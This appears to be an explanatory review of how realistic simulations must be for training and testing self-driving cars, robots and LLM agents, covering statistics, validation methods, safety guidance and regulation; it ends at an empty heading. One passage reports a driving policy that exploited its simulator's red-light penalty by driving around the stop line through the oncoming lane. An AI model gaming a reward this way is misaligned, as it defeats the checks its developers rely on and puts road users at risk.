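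A developer who wants an average, such as the mean stopping distance, can use many fast runs to correct a smaller number of slow ones. Suppose the slow simulator gives an average of 20 metres over 100 scenarios, while the fast simulator gives 18 metres over the same 100 but 17 metres over 1,000. The first 100 were apparently harder than usual, adding about 1 metre to the average, so a better estimate is 20 − 1 = 19 metres. The fast simulator's distances are about 2 metres too short throughout, but this error cancels because the correction uses only the difference between its two averages.

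In general, let Y be the result in the slow simulator and X the result in the fast one. The developer runs n scenarios in both and further scenarios only in the fast one, which makes N fast runs in total. The estimate is

mean of Y over n runs + β × (mean of X over N runs − mean of X over n runs)

The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average for the slow simulator, however inaccurate the fast one is. It is not necessarily right for the real world. If σ_Y and σ_X are the standard deviations of the two results and r is their correlation, the variance of the estimate is

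σ_Y²/n + (β²σ_X² − 2βrσ_Xσ_Y) × (1/n − 1/N)

This is smallest at β = rσ_Y/σ_X, where it becomes

σ_Y² × ((1 − r²)/n + r²/N)

The fast simulator can predict a share r² of the variation between scenarios, and fast runs average this share out. Only slow runs reduce the rest.

Suppose a slow run takes k times as long as a fast one, and the budget is enough for B slow runs. Then n + N/k = B, and the best division has r√k/√(1 − r²) fast runs for every slow run. Inserting this into the variance gives σ_Y²/B × (√(1 − r²) + r/√k)². Spending the whole budget on slow runs would give σ_Y²/B, so at equal cost

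variance with both simulators ÷ variance with the slow one alone = (√(1 − r²) + r/√k)²

The table applies this to a budget of 1,000 slow runs.

| Correlation r | Cost ratio k | Slow runs | Fast runs | Variance compared with slow runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 492 | 2,032 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 829 | 17,114 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 776 | 896 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.9 and a fast simulator that runs four times as fast as the slow one, using both saves the developer about a fifth of the computing time for the same precision. If the fast simulator is 100 times as fast, the saving is almost three quarters. With a correlation of 0.5 and a fast simulator that is only four times as fast, using both is worse than using the slow one alone, because the 896 fast runs take as long as 224 slow ones and don't provide enough information to make up for that time.

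The fast simulator is worth using only if r exceeds 2√k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.8 for a simulator that is four times as fast, and about 0.2 for one that is 100 times as fast. Developers can estimate r from a small trial, but with 50 paired scenarios and a true correlation of 0.8, the standard error is still about 0.05. Chaudhuri and Willcox give a version of the formula for any number of fast simulators. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) points out that the value of each simulator then depends on what the others already contribute.

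### Why failure rates need a closer match

Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that, for a failure rate, the correlation that matters is between the simulators' pass-or-fail results, not between the underlying measurements. Two simulators can produce very similar stopping distances and still differ in which cars stop in time.

Two simulators can also agree often even when the correlation between their verdicts is low. Suppose each reports a failure in 5% of scenarios, and both report a failure in the same 2%. They agree on 94% of scenarios, but mostly because most scenarios are harmless. The correlation between their verdicts is only (0.02 − 0.05²) / (0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.37. At that correlation, the fast simulator would have to be at least 27 times as fast to be useful under the formula.

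The simulators in *SimFusion* are far from meeting this condition. They agreed on at most 78.5% of scenarios, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. The correlation between their verdicts therefore cannot have exceeded about 0.25, however the disagreements were split. It would have to be above 0.96 if one simulator took 1.8 times as long to run as the other, or above 0.8 if it took 4 times as long. The sample deliberately contained many dangerous scenarios, so these figures might differ for ordinary traffic, but the gap is so large that this formula is unlikely to have helped.

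For rare failures, the developer can instead use the fast simulator to choose scenarios for the slow one. In the method that Chaudhuri and Willcox describe, the developer runs many fast simulations, fits a distribution to the scenarios that fail, and draws the slow runs from this distribution. Importance weights then correct for the change in how often each scenario appears. Only the slow simulator's results determine which runs count as failures, so errors in the fast one make the estimate less efficient but not wrong on average, provided that every possible scenario has some chance of selection. If that chance is tiny for an important kind of failure, the developer can still miss it, as with the drone that was tested only in gusts from one side.

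### Vast amounts of simple simulation for driving

Training usually needs far more simulation than testing, so speed matters even more. The strongest case for simple simulators comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. The policy learned by self-play, meaning that copies of it also controlled the other road users, so the traffic became more capable as the policy did.

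The Gigaflow simulator gives each car the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with points that mark the lanes and road edges, but no camera images. Training took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors and cost less than 5 dollars per million kilometres, or 8,000 dollars in total. It involved more than a trillion agent-steps, and a renderer that produces 50 images a second would need over 600 years to provide one image for each.

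Gigaflow makes its data less clean by adding noise to each car's own state and movements and hiding some of the surroundings. It also varies how cautious each driver is, so some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Without further training, the policy trained in it outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which use recordings from real streets. On one of these it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of the collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. All the tests were in simulation, and all three benchmarks control the surrounding cars with fairly simple rules.

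Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach for a car in Tartu, Estonia, with much weaker results. On one set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, but the amount of simulation does not explain the whole gap. The two policies scored almost the same even though one had learned from 57 years of simulated driving and the other from 630, although their designs also differed.

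Some failures came from the simulator's rules. At red lights, the simulator penalised cars for crossing a line that covered only their own lane. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. More runs cannot correct this behaviour if the simulator rewards it. The researchers propose a further penalty for driving through a junction on red, which would barely increase the running time.

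Small variations in the physics also had a large effect for the little computation they added. The simulator multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little.

Self-play may not be the reason for Gigaflow's success. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among recorded and rule-controlled traffic, and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Large amounts of interactive practice may matter more than what controls the other cars.

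These studies provide good evidence that simple simulation can teach a car how to behave in traffic when it is given the location of everything around it, but little evidence about perception. *Pictura* (2026) notes that hardly any on-board sensor could supply the information that such policies receive. Sisask and colleagues likewise think their policy must be trained with hidden objects and detection errors before it can drive in Tartu.

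### Tasks for which more detail helps

The best use of simulation time for a robot depends on which part of the movement it has to learn. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) trained policies to guide Spot, a four-legged robot, through buildings. One version of the simulator calculated the robot's physical dynamics in detail, while the other just moved the robot as commanded. The policy trained in the simple version transferred better to the real robot. The policy trained in the detailed version succeeded in only 20–60% of attempts, and its simulated and real paths did not match.

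The simple simulator was faster, so the policy got more practice in the same time, and it contained no inaccurate leg physics for the policy to adapt to. The direct comparison covered only five routes, and its result applies to tasks in which the policy chooses a direction and speed and other software moves the legs. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) reviews similar results for navigation and driving, and notes that the advantage of simple simulators is clearest when training time is short.

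Handling objects is different, because the policy has to control the contact itself. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots entirely in simulation to work from camera images and written instructions, then tested them in more than 10,000 real trials. More realistic images and physics consistently improved the real results, but the gains became smaller once the simulation was fairly realistic. Beyond that point, the time may be better spent on variety. Varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying textures or lighting.

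Realism also affects whether simulated tests rank robot policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) found that correct ranking depended mainly on the simulator. Replacing the object the robot had to pick up changed the policies' success rates but not their order.

Developers can make some parts of a simulator more detailed than others. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a boat that collects floating waste. Its developers isolated individual components in field trials, ranked the errors by their effect on the boat's control policy and improved the simulator where the policy was most sensitive. For this boat, improving the model of how the motors respond helped more than making the sensor noise more accurate. The researchers warn that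 this ranking may not apply to other machines, but the same procedure can be used to rank the errors for those machines.

### Training in the fast simulator first

Developers can also train a policy in a fast simulator and move to a more detailed one later. Much of what a policy has to learn at first, such as staying on the road, is the same in both, so there is little reason to spend simulation time on detailed images before the policy has learned these basics.

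Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, used this approach for a policy that drives from camera images. They first trained a small teacher policy by self-play for 25 billion agent-steps in a simulator without images. The teacher received exact positions, so each step took little compute.

They then trained a larger student policy on simple images in which cars are plain boxes and lanes are flat strips. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws these about 1,000 times as fast as a photorealistic simulator at the same resolution. The student controlled all the cars, and at each moment the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in the same position, so the student also learned to recover from its own mistakes. In a test with a smaller network, learning from the teacher took about 1/3,000 as many steps as trial and error to reach the same score.

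Finally, the researchers adapted the student to real camera images. They paired each real image with a simple drawing of the same scene and trained the part of the network that processes images to produce similar internal values for both. They left the rest of the network, including the part that plans the route, unchanged. When they left out the direct comparison of these values, the score in a photorealistic simulator fell from 33.2 to 18.5 out of 100.

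In that simulator, the best student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on recordings of human driving. The student did worse in the most extreme scenarios, scoring 21.6 against 32.5. The researchers attribute this to caution, because the student often gave way to aggressive cars and got stuck, while the other policy drove fast enough to escape them. Across all the tests, the student's collisions happened at an average of 2 metres per second, compared with 5 for the other policy.

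*TerraTransfer* (2026) uses a similar sequence, with a teacher trained by self-play in TerraZero on real maps but without recorded human driving. For robots that handle objects, *SLAC* (2025) uses a crude simulator that may be too inaccurate to teach the whole task but can teach reusable movements. The robot then learns to combine these movements in the real world. Learning the movements in simulation first shortens the real-world training, which is slow and potentially dangerous.

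Developers can also use both simulators at every stage. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the policy in the direction that seems to improve its score, and this direction is very uncertain when there are few runs. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) applies the two-simulator estimate to this direction, using many runs of the fast simulator to reduce the noise in a few runs of the slow one. The two simulators' results must be strongly correlated, which is hard to achieve because small differences can soon lead a policy along different paths. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore restarts the fast simulator from states recorded in the slow one.

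How to divide the budget between the stages is less clear. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) compared several plans for a simulated running robot. Using only the least accurate or only the most accurate simulator was clearly worse than using several. With a large budget, splitting it equally among the simulators and using them in order of increasing accuracy did almost as well as choosing the simulator adaptively. However, the less accurate simulators differed from the most accurate one only in settings such as the strength of gravity, a much simpler error than missing rain or poorly modelled contact.

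Later stages also cannot easily add what the early ones left out. Gigapixel's boxes and strips cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Its last stage trains the network to convert real images into the same internal values that the simple drawings produce. No drawing shows a mattress on the road, so even if the camera records one clearly, the planner has never had to drive around one.

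## How can a developer show that a simulation is realistic enough?

To show that a simulation is realistic enough, a developer has to compare it with the real world and decide how large a difference is acceptable for the intended use. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the developer compares | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
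| Similar appearance | Simulated and real data, by eye | Details that people overlook but a network uses |
| Small statistical distance | The average and spread of the two datasets | Realistic data in the wrong place or at the wrong time |
| Matching outputs | The system's answers to a real scene and a simulated copy | Right answers for the wrong reason |
| Matching evidence | The parts of both scenes that determined the answers | Mistakes in identifying those parts |
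| Success in the world | Results of simulated and real runs | Conditions that nobody tried |

### Appearance and statistical distance

People are poor judges of simulated data because a network can use details people miss, as the synthetic pictures of big cats and bears showed. One engineer interviewed by Song and colleagues also found it hard to judge how realistic simulated camera images and lidar point clouds were.

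Statistical measures are less subjective. A common one for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A standard image network first converts every image into a list of numbers. If it produced only one number per image, the distance would be

FID = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the simulated and the real images, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. With averages of 5.0 and 5.2 and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, the FID is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. Most of this distance arises because the simulated images vary too little, a common fault of over-idealised simulations.

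The FID compares two whole collections of images, so it does not measure whether the right image appears at the right moment. If a simulator displayed real photographs in the wrong places, the FID could be zero, but a robot could not learn to navigate from them.

### The same answer for the same reason

Developers can measure how a simulation affects the system under test by using matched pairs, each consisting of a real scene and a simulated copy. If F is the system, the copy passes when

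difference between F(simulated scene) and F(real scene) ≤ ε

and the developer chooses the limit ε. However, the system may give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a car might steer left in the real scene because of a pedestrian, and in the copy because of a road sign. The two answers would no longer match if somebody removed the sign.

*Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) therefore also compares the image features that determined the system's answers. Its program looks for the smallest change to an image that would alter the answer. If changing a lane marking alters the steering angle and changing a cloud does not, the program highlights the marking. It maps these highlights for the real image and for the simulated copy, reduces each map to a 16-by-16 grid, and averages the squared differences between matching cells.

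The study used 2,126 pairs from KITTI, a collection of real driving recordings, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates some of those recordings with the same camera path. It tested two functions of the driving network YOLOP, marking the drivable area and marking the lane lines, and a separate network that predicts the steering angle.

More similar outputs did not reliably come with more similar maps. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that they always did. The correlation was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for the drivable area and 0.13 for lane lines.

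For one pair, the researchers adjusted the image generator so that the system would mark the same drivable area in both images. The difference between the answers fell by 74%, but the difference between the maps rose by 16%. This is only one pair, and the difference between the maps still rose by 7% when the adjustment took them into account. Over all the test pairs, including the maps in the adjustment reduced the average map difference by 0.064 for steering, but by only 0.025 for the drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. The last two reductions are very small compared with the limits of almost 0.6 for these functions.

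Safaei and colleagues set those limits so that 90% of the simulated images in a calibration set would pass. This method identifies a simulator's least realistic images, but it cannot show that the simulator is good, because 90% would pass even if all the images were poor. They also mention basing the limits on matched pairs of real images, which would be more informative because it shows how much the maps differ when no simulation is involved.

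### How reliable is the comparison of evidence?

The same group tested the method more strictly in a later study, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026). They trained ten image generators to imitate Virtual KITTI 2, then used the same three driving functions to compare 96 real images with the ten generated copies of each, making 2,880 comparisons.

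In 426 of these pairs (14.8%), the generated image ranked well for appearance and matching outputs but badly for matching evidence. In one, the steering angles had an agreement score of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1, but the maps highlighted different parts of the scene. Across all pairs, poles, traffic lights and vegetation influenced the outputs less in the generated images than in the real ones. A developer can use such a pattern to identify which objects to improve.

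If appearance and outputs were unrelated to the maps, about 389 comparisons (13.5%) would have fallen into this group by chance. The study found only 37 more. Convincing images were therefore about as likely as others to conceal a change of evidence. The appearance score measured how closely each image resembled the Virtual KITTI 2 rendering, so a high score does not mean that the image resembled the photograph.

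The average agreement between steering angles was only 0.32, so simply comparing the outputs would have revealed problems with many of the generated images. Developers should make that comparison first because it takes less computing time than making the maps. A map takes about a second per image and function, and the whole set took about 50 minutes.

To test whether the maps can reveal that a network steers for the wrong reason, Safaei and colleagues added a small patch to every image and trained a copy of the steering network to steer by the patch's brightness. They trained another copy on images with the same kind of patch, but this copy continued to steer by the road. On 60 test images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network. The maps for the copy that used the patch highlighted the patch 3.5 times as strongly as chance would predict, and they differed from the original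 network's maps about twice as much as the other copy's maps did. The method therefore worked for steering, but the researchers could not build a similar test for the two YOLOP functions.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on the method used to compute the maps. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with a second method, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the answer. The map differences calculated with the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for the drivable area, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. For steering and lane lines, a developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same image, depending on the method. Unreliability may also partly explain why the maps were so weakly related to the outputs, since measurement errors hide real relationships.

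Training the generators to produce matching maps also failed to improve them significantly over ordinary training, although it had helped in the earlier study. The two studies adjusted their generators in different ways and used different tests, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Matching evidence is therefore a useful additional check, but not yet clearly a stronger one than matching outputs. Safaei and colleagues recommend treating a large difference between the maps as a reason to examine the simulation, but not concluding from a small difference that the system is safe.

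### A robot that succeeded in simulation and failed in reality

A robot's movements change what its sensors register next, so individual images cannot show everything a simulator has to get right. Qian, Luo and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity ...* with a robot arm that holds an ultrasound probe against an artificial abdomen. The arm's policy uses the ultrasound images to move the probe to a target view. An attempt succeeds if the probe ends up within 3 millimetres and 5 degrees of the target.

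The researchers measured how the image features change when the probe moves, both in simulation and in reality. The difference between the two usually grows with the size of the movement. They call the steepest rate of growth the sensitivity of the mismatch, and their analysis shows why it is important. Near the target, and under certain assumptions,

next error ≤ (ρ + kL) × current error + β

The error is the probe's typical distance from the target, and ρ is the factor by which the policy reduces it at each step in simulation. L is the sensitivity, k depends on the policy and the robot, and β contains errors that do not depend on the movement, such as random flicker.

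Suppose ρ is 0.8 and β is 0.2 millimetres. If kL is 0.1, the error after each step is at most 0.9 times the previous error plus 0.2 millimetres, so it eventually settles at no more than 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 millimetres. If kL is 0.15, this limit rises to 4 millimetres, which is too much for the task. If kL is 0.2 or more, the formula no longer guarantees that the probe approaches the target, even though the policy works perfectly in simulation.

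For the main experiment, the researchers recorded real ultrasound images at known positions. Their simulator returned these images as the policy moved the probe, but took each one from a slightly wrong position. The displacement was fixed for each probe position, varied between positions, and was zero at the target. Only the relationship between movement and image was therefore wrong. The table shows eight of the ten displacements, with 100 real attempts for each.

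| Average displacement | FID | Sensitivity | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 11.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 mm | 1.10 | 11.6 | 100% | 98% |
| 3.5 mm | 0.67 | 13.0 | 100% | 89% |
| 5 mm | 0.67 | 18.1 | 100% | 69% |
| 7.5 mm | 0.71 | 21.1 | 94% | 35% |
| 10 mm | 0.73 | 22.4 | 78% | 11% |
| 15 mm | 0.86 | 29.9 | 45% | 4% |
| 25 mm | 0.63 | 54.8 | 16% | 4% |

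With a displacement of 5 millimetres, the policy succeeded in all 100 simulated attempts but only 69 real ones. The FID did not reflect this gap and was slightly better than with no displacement. The sensitivity had risen from 11 to 18, and its rank correlation with real success across all ten displacements was about −0.92.

A second experiment used a complete simulator that generates its own ultrasound images. When the researchers distorted how the anatomy changed as the probe moved, success in simulation stayed at 99% or 100%, but real success fell from 98% to zero. With this simulator, the robot still succeeded in all 100 real attempts at a sensitivity of 133, whereas in the first experiment it succeeded only 11 times at a sensitivity of 22. The measure can therefore help to rank versions of one simulator, but a limit that suits one simulator may be wrong for another.

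Low sensitivity was not sufficient either. The researchers trained policies on images from several existing generators. CUT had a sensitivity of 43, not much higher than the 32 of their own simulator, but its images were less realistic, with an FID of 63 compared with 30. Its policy succeeded in only 7 of 100 real attempts. UVCGAN2 had the best FID, at 22, but its sensitivity was 904 and its policy never succeeded on the robot. Developers therefore need to check both how realistic the individual images are and how they change.

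The timing of random noise also affected real-world performance. The simulator normally keeps the random input to its image generator fixed throughout a run. When Qian and colleagues instead drew a new random input for every frame, the policy's real-world success rate fell from 98% to 55%, although the policy still succeeded every time in simulation.

With the unaltered simulator, the robot succeeded in 390 of 400 attempts across four target views. This is strong evidence for the task as tested, but tests on an artificial abdomen cannot establish how often the robot would succeed with patients. Real trials also provide little information about rare failures. If a robot succeeds in all of 100 attempts, the rule of three implies only that its failure rate is probably below 3%.

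### What practitioners trust simulation for

Eight of the nine experts interviewed by Song and colleagues described a series of tests that starts with models and software and gradually adds real components until it includes the whole vehicle. They use simulation to test large numbers of scenarios and rare or dangerous situations, and it also makes the cause of a failure easier to isolate. They return to physical tests when the result depends on hardware, delays or sensors.

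The experts considered perception particularly difficult to test in simulation. Two of them said that lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to simulate. Scenes reconstructed from recordings with newer methods look more realistic, but reflections and materials that change shape are still difficult to reproduce.

The model tested in simulation may also differ from the one in the car. One expert reported that networks can behave differently after engineers compress and convert them for the vehicle's smaller computer. Even a perfect simulation of the road would miss these differences if it were run only with the original model, so companies rerun the simulations with the converted one.

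As with coverage, none of the experts reported an established method for deciding when simulated scenarios are realistic enough. They described what some companies do, but Song and colleagues did not observe the tests.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives a more detailed account of what can go wrong. TIGARS, a research project on the safety of self-driving vehicles, tested a golf cart that uses cameras, lidar and an object-recognition network to control its speed. The team ran tests in a fully virtual environment and in a laboratory, where the real cart drove on rollers in front of printed panels.

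Simulating the complete lidar scan in the virtual environment took too long, so the team used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. Even on a very powerful computer, the simulator processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, which would put it half a minute behind after ten minutes. The delays also varied between runs, so the team could not repeat a test exactly.

Laboratory tests revealed three problems that had not appeared in the virtual tests. The cart often failed to recognise the vehicle ahead, after a single braking command it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely, and its lidar missed some obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The braking problem was a real weakness, because one false alarm could stop the cart. The recognition problem came at least partly from the laboratory, where the panel showed the back of a car surrounded by blank white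 space and the network often classified the whole panel as a bed.

The room was also so small that the team had to scale down all the distances. The camera's measurements varied widely at these short distances, although they had been fairly accurate at the distances the team had designed the cart for. A test with real hardware can therefore be less realistic than a virtual one in some respects, and developers have to justify its realism too.

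In *Using simulation*, a summary of the project's advice, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai recommend that developers establish confidence in the quality of the simulation software, the fidelity of the sensor data, and both positive and negative results. The advice includes no numerical limits.

### What safety guidance requires

Safety engineers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A widely known method for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, require developers to specify and check four properties of their data:

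- Relevance: the data matches the intended use. For example, a car's training images should come from cameras mounted at a similar height.
- Completeness: the data covers the operating conditions, such as all the times of day at which the car will drive.
- Accuracy: the measurements and labels are correct.
- Balance: no important group is too rare. In a model that detected kidney failure, for example, 93.6% of the training patients were men.

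Realism is mainly a matter of relevance, which requires developers to consider the gap between their data and the real environment. For simulated data, explanatory notes in the guidance advise developers to identify what the simulator simplifies and demonstrate that these simplifications make no material difference to safety. The notes also recommend recording the simulator's settings so that others can reproduce the data. According to the notes, the simulator may also need its own approval. The advice in these notes is not a requirement of the method.

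AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data, which the people developing the model are not allowed to see. This prevents them from adjusting the model until it passes. The same precaution makes sense for the recordings that developers use to check a simulator.

The guidance contains numerical examples, such as locating every pedestrian to within 50 centimetres, but developers have to set and justify their own limits. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply the method to road signs. Their example dataset has too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. This makes the dataset more complete, but it could also make it less relevant if synthetic rain affects a network differently from real rain, which the example does not test.

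The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard, that complements the car industry's existing safety standards. It covers datasets from requirements to validation, but developers have to derive the numerical targets from their own safety analysis.

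Aviation is moving from guidance to rules. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, issued a second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy artificial intelligence, meant to support the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It was the first of two steps, and EASA planned to propose in 2026 how to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

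Research for EASA shows why general limits are difficult to set. For *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the MLEAP Consortium, which included Airbus Protect, tested methods for judging whether a dataset is complete and representative. It identified more than 15 factors that affect these properties, but none of the methods could isolate even some of them. The methods helped structure an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. These findings are the consortium's and do not represent EASA's official position.

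### What the law requires

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles, manufacturers may use virtual tests if they can show that their simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce real data, whether their data and algorithms are sound, what training their users need, and whether they suit the intended purpose.

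Manufacturers have to compare virtual and physical tests, using measures such as the vehicle's position, its speed and the moment it starts to brake, and estimate the remaining uncertainty. The regulation sets no numerical limit for how closely the tests must agree, so manufacturers define one as part of their analysis, and the approval authority assesses the result. For the safety of the vehicle itself, the regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A manufacturer could not confirm such a low rate with physical tests alone, so much of the evidence has to come from simulations.

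UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or road. They must show that the simulation tool is valid for the scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests, but the regulation does not specify how strong the correlation must be.

Leaving these limits to developers makes sense because the acceptable error depends on the test. An error of 10 centimetres in a pedestrian's position hardly affects a motorway test but could decide the result of a parking test. But developers then define the standard that their own simulator has to meet. They can reduce this conflict of interest by setting the limit before they see the results and by having an independent assessor examine their reasons for it.

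### Realism where no real data exists

The main objection to all these methods is that they can check realism only against real data, which developers lack in the situations where they most need simulation. Matched pairs require a real scene, and the ultrasound measure requires real images from known positions. For example, nobody can collect hundreds of recordings of children running in front of fast-moving cars. There are several replies, but none fully answers the objection.

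Developers can check the parts of a rare event separately. They can measure how lidar responds to heavy rain, how tyres grip a wet road and how a child-sized dummy reflects laser pulses, and then combine the three models. This is much safer than staging the event, but the combined simulation can still be wrong even if each model is accurate. For example, it might leave out spray from another vehicle that would hide the child from the lidar.

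Developers can also check the simulator under milder conditions and extrapolate. Suppose the simulated stopping distance is always 5% too short. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the real car stops from 50 km/h in about 14 metres, so the error is 0.7 metres. From 100 km/h it stops in about 56 metres, so the error would be 2.8 metres. A developer can allow for this if the same physics applies at both speeds. But on a very wet road, the tyres may lose contact with the surface somewhere between the two speeds, and tests at 50 km/h would not reveal that.

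Developers can vary an unknown value over its whole plausible range. If a simulated car stops in time at every plausible level of friction, the exact level does not affect the conclusion. If the result changes within the range, developers know they need to measure friction. This works only for uncertainties that somebody has identified, so it cannot reveal an effect that is missing from the simulation.

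Safaei and colleagues suggest a different use of their method for scenes without a real counterpart. Developers can change one thing in a simulated scene, such as the weather, and check whether the system still relies on the same features and whether those features stay within the range observed in real scenes. A sudden change would warrant investigation. However, the first check would miss a simulation artefact that is present in every version of the scene, because the system could rely on it consistently.

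A simulated failure is easier to check than a simulated pass. If a car hits a pedestrian in simulation, engineers can often recreate the scenario on a test track with a dummy and see whether the real car hits it too. They cannot do this for millions of passes, and nothing indicates which ones are wrong. Without real data to compare against, simulation is therefore better suited to finding problems than to showing that none remain.

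If the evidence is still insufficient, a developer can limit the conditions in which the system operates. A company that has no reliable data on heavy rain can keep its cars from driving themselves in it, collect recordings with human drivers and compare them with the simulator's predictions. This is slow, and it does not help with events that can occur in any weather, such as a child running into the road.

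## Does the same problem arise for AI agents trained with simulated users and tools?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a program that looks up an order or cancels a flight. To train one, developers simulate the tools' replies with ordinary programs or another language model. The agent often also needs a customer to talk to, and a second language model usually plays that part. These simulations are often too clean as well, and the person is the hardest part to imitate.

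τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, shows the usual arrangement. Each task gives the simulated customer a goal and some private details, such as a name and postcode. The agent gets the company's rules and access to a database of orders or flights. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the expected final state, and the agent passes or fails accordingly.

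Simulated customers are typically patient and clear, and simulated tools always respond. The records are also tidy, whereas a real company may have two accounts for the same customer. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same assumptions in automatically generated training environments. An agent trained in such an environment has little reason to learn to question a strange reply or to ask again.

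### Real customers on τ-bench

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so only the customer changed.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier when they served as simulated users, and with some of them the success rate reached 77.8%. At that rate, almost 40% of the failures that occur with people are missing from the simulation.

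The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers.

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggesting a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after an error, and wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same questions in full sentences, confirmed the order number and thanked the agent. It needed three turns, compared with eight for the person.

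The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A simulated customer that makes the agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

An agent can also get a realistic success rate with a simulated customer that doesn't communicate like a real one. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates at five levels of task difficulty. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people.

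Simulated feedback was also too favourable. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human, on a scale with a range of two points. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. The results of the automatic database check often differed from the participants' judgements. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of τ-bench's tasks and checks contain known errors, which may affect these figures.

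The participants lived in the United States, mostly spoke English as their first language, and were only playing a role. Someone who has really lost a flight may be less patient, so the gap in practice could be larger than the measured one.

An earlier comparison also found that simulated users ask for too much at once. In Wang, Geng and colleagues' *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), 146 people and simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with AI assistants. Except when planning gifts, the simulated users more often requested a complete plan at the start, while people tended to work it out step by step. This comparison is less strict than the one on τ-bench, because the people talked to several different assistants while the simulated users talked only to GPT models.

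### Making simulated customers less cooperative

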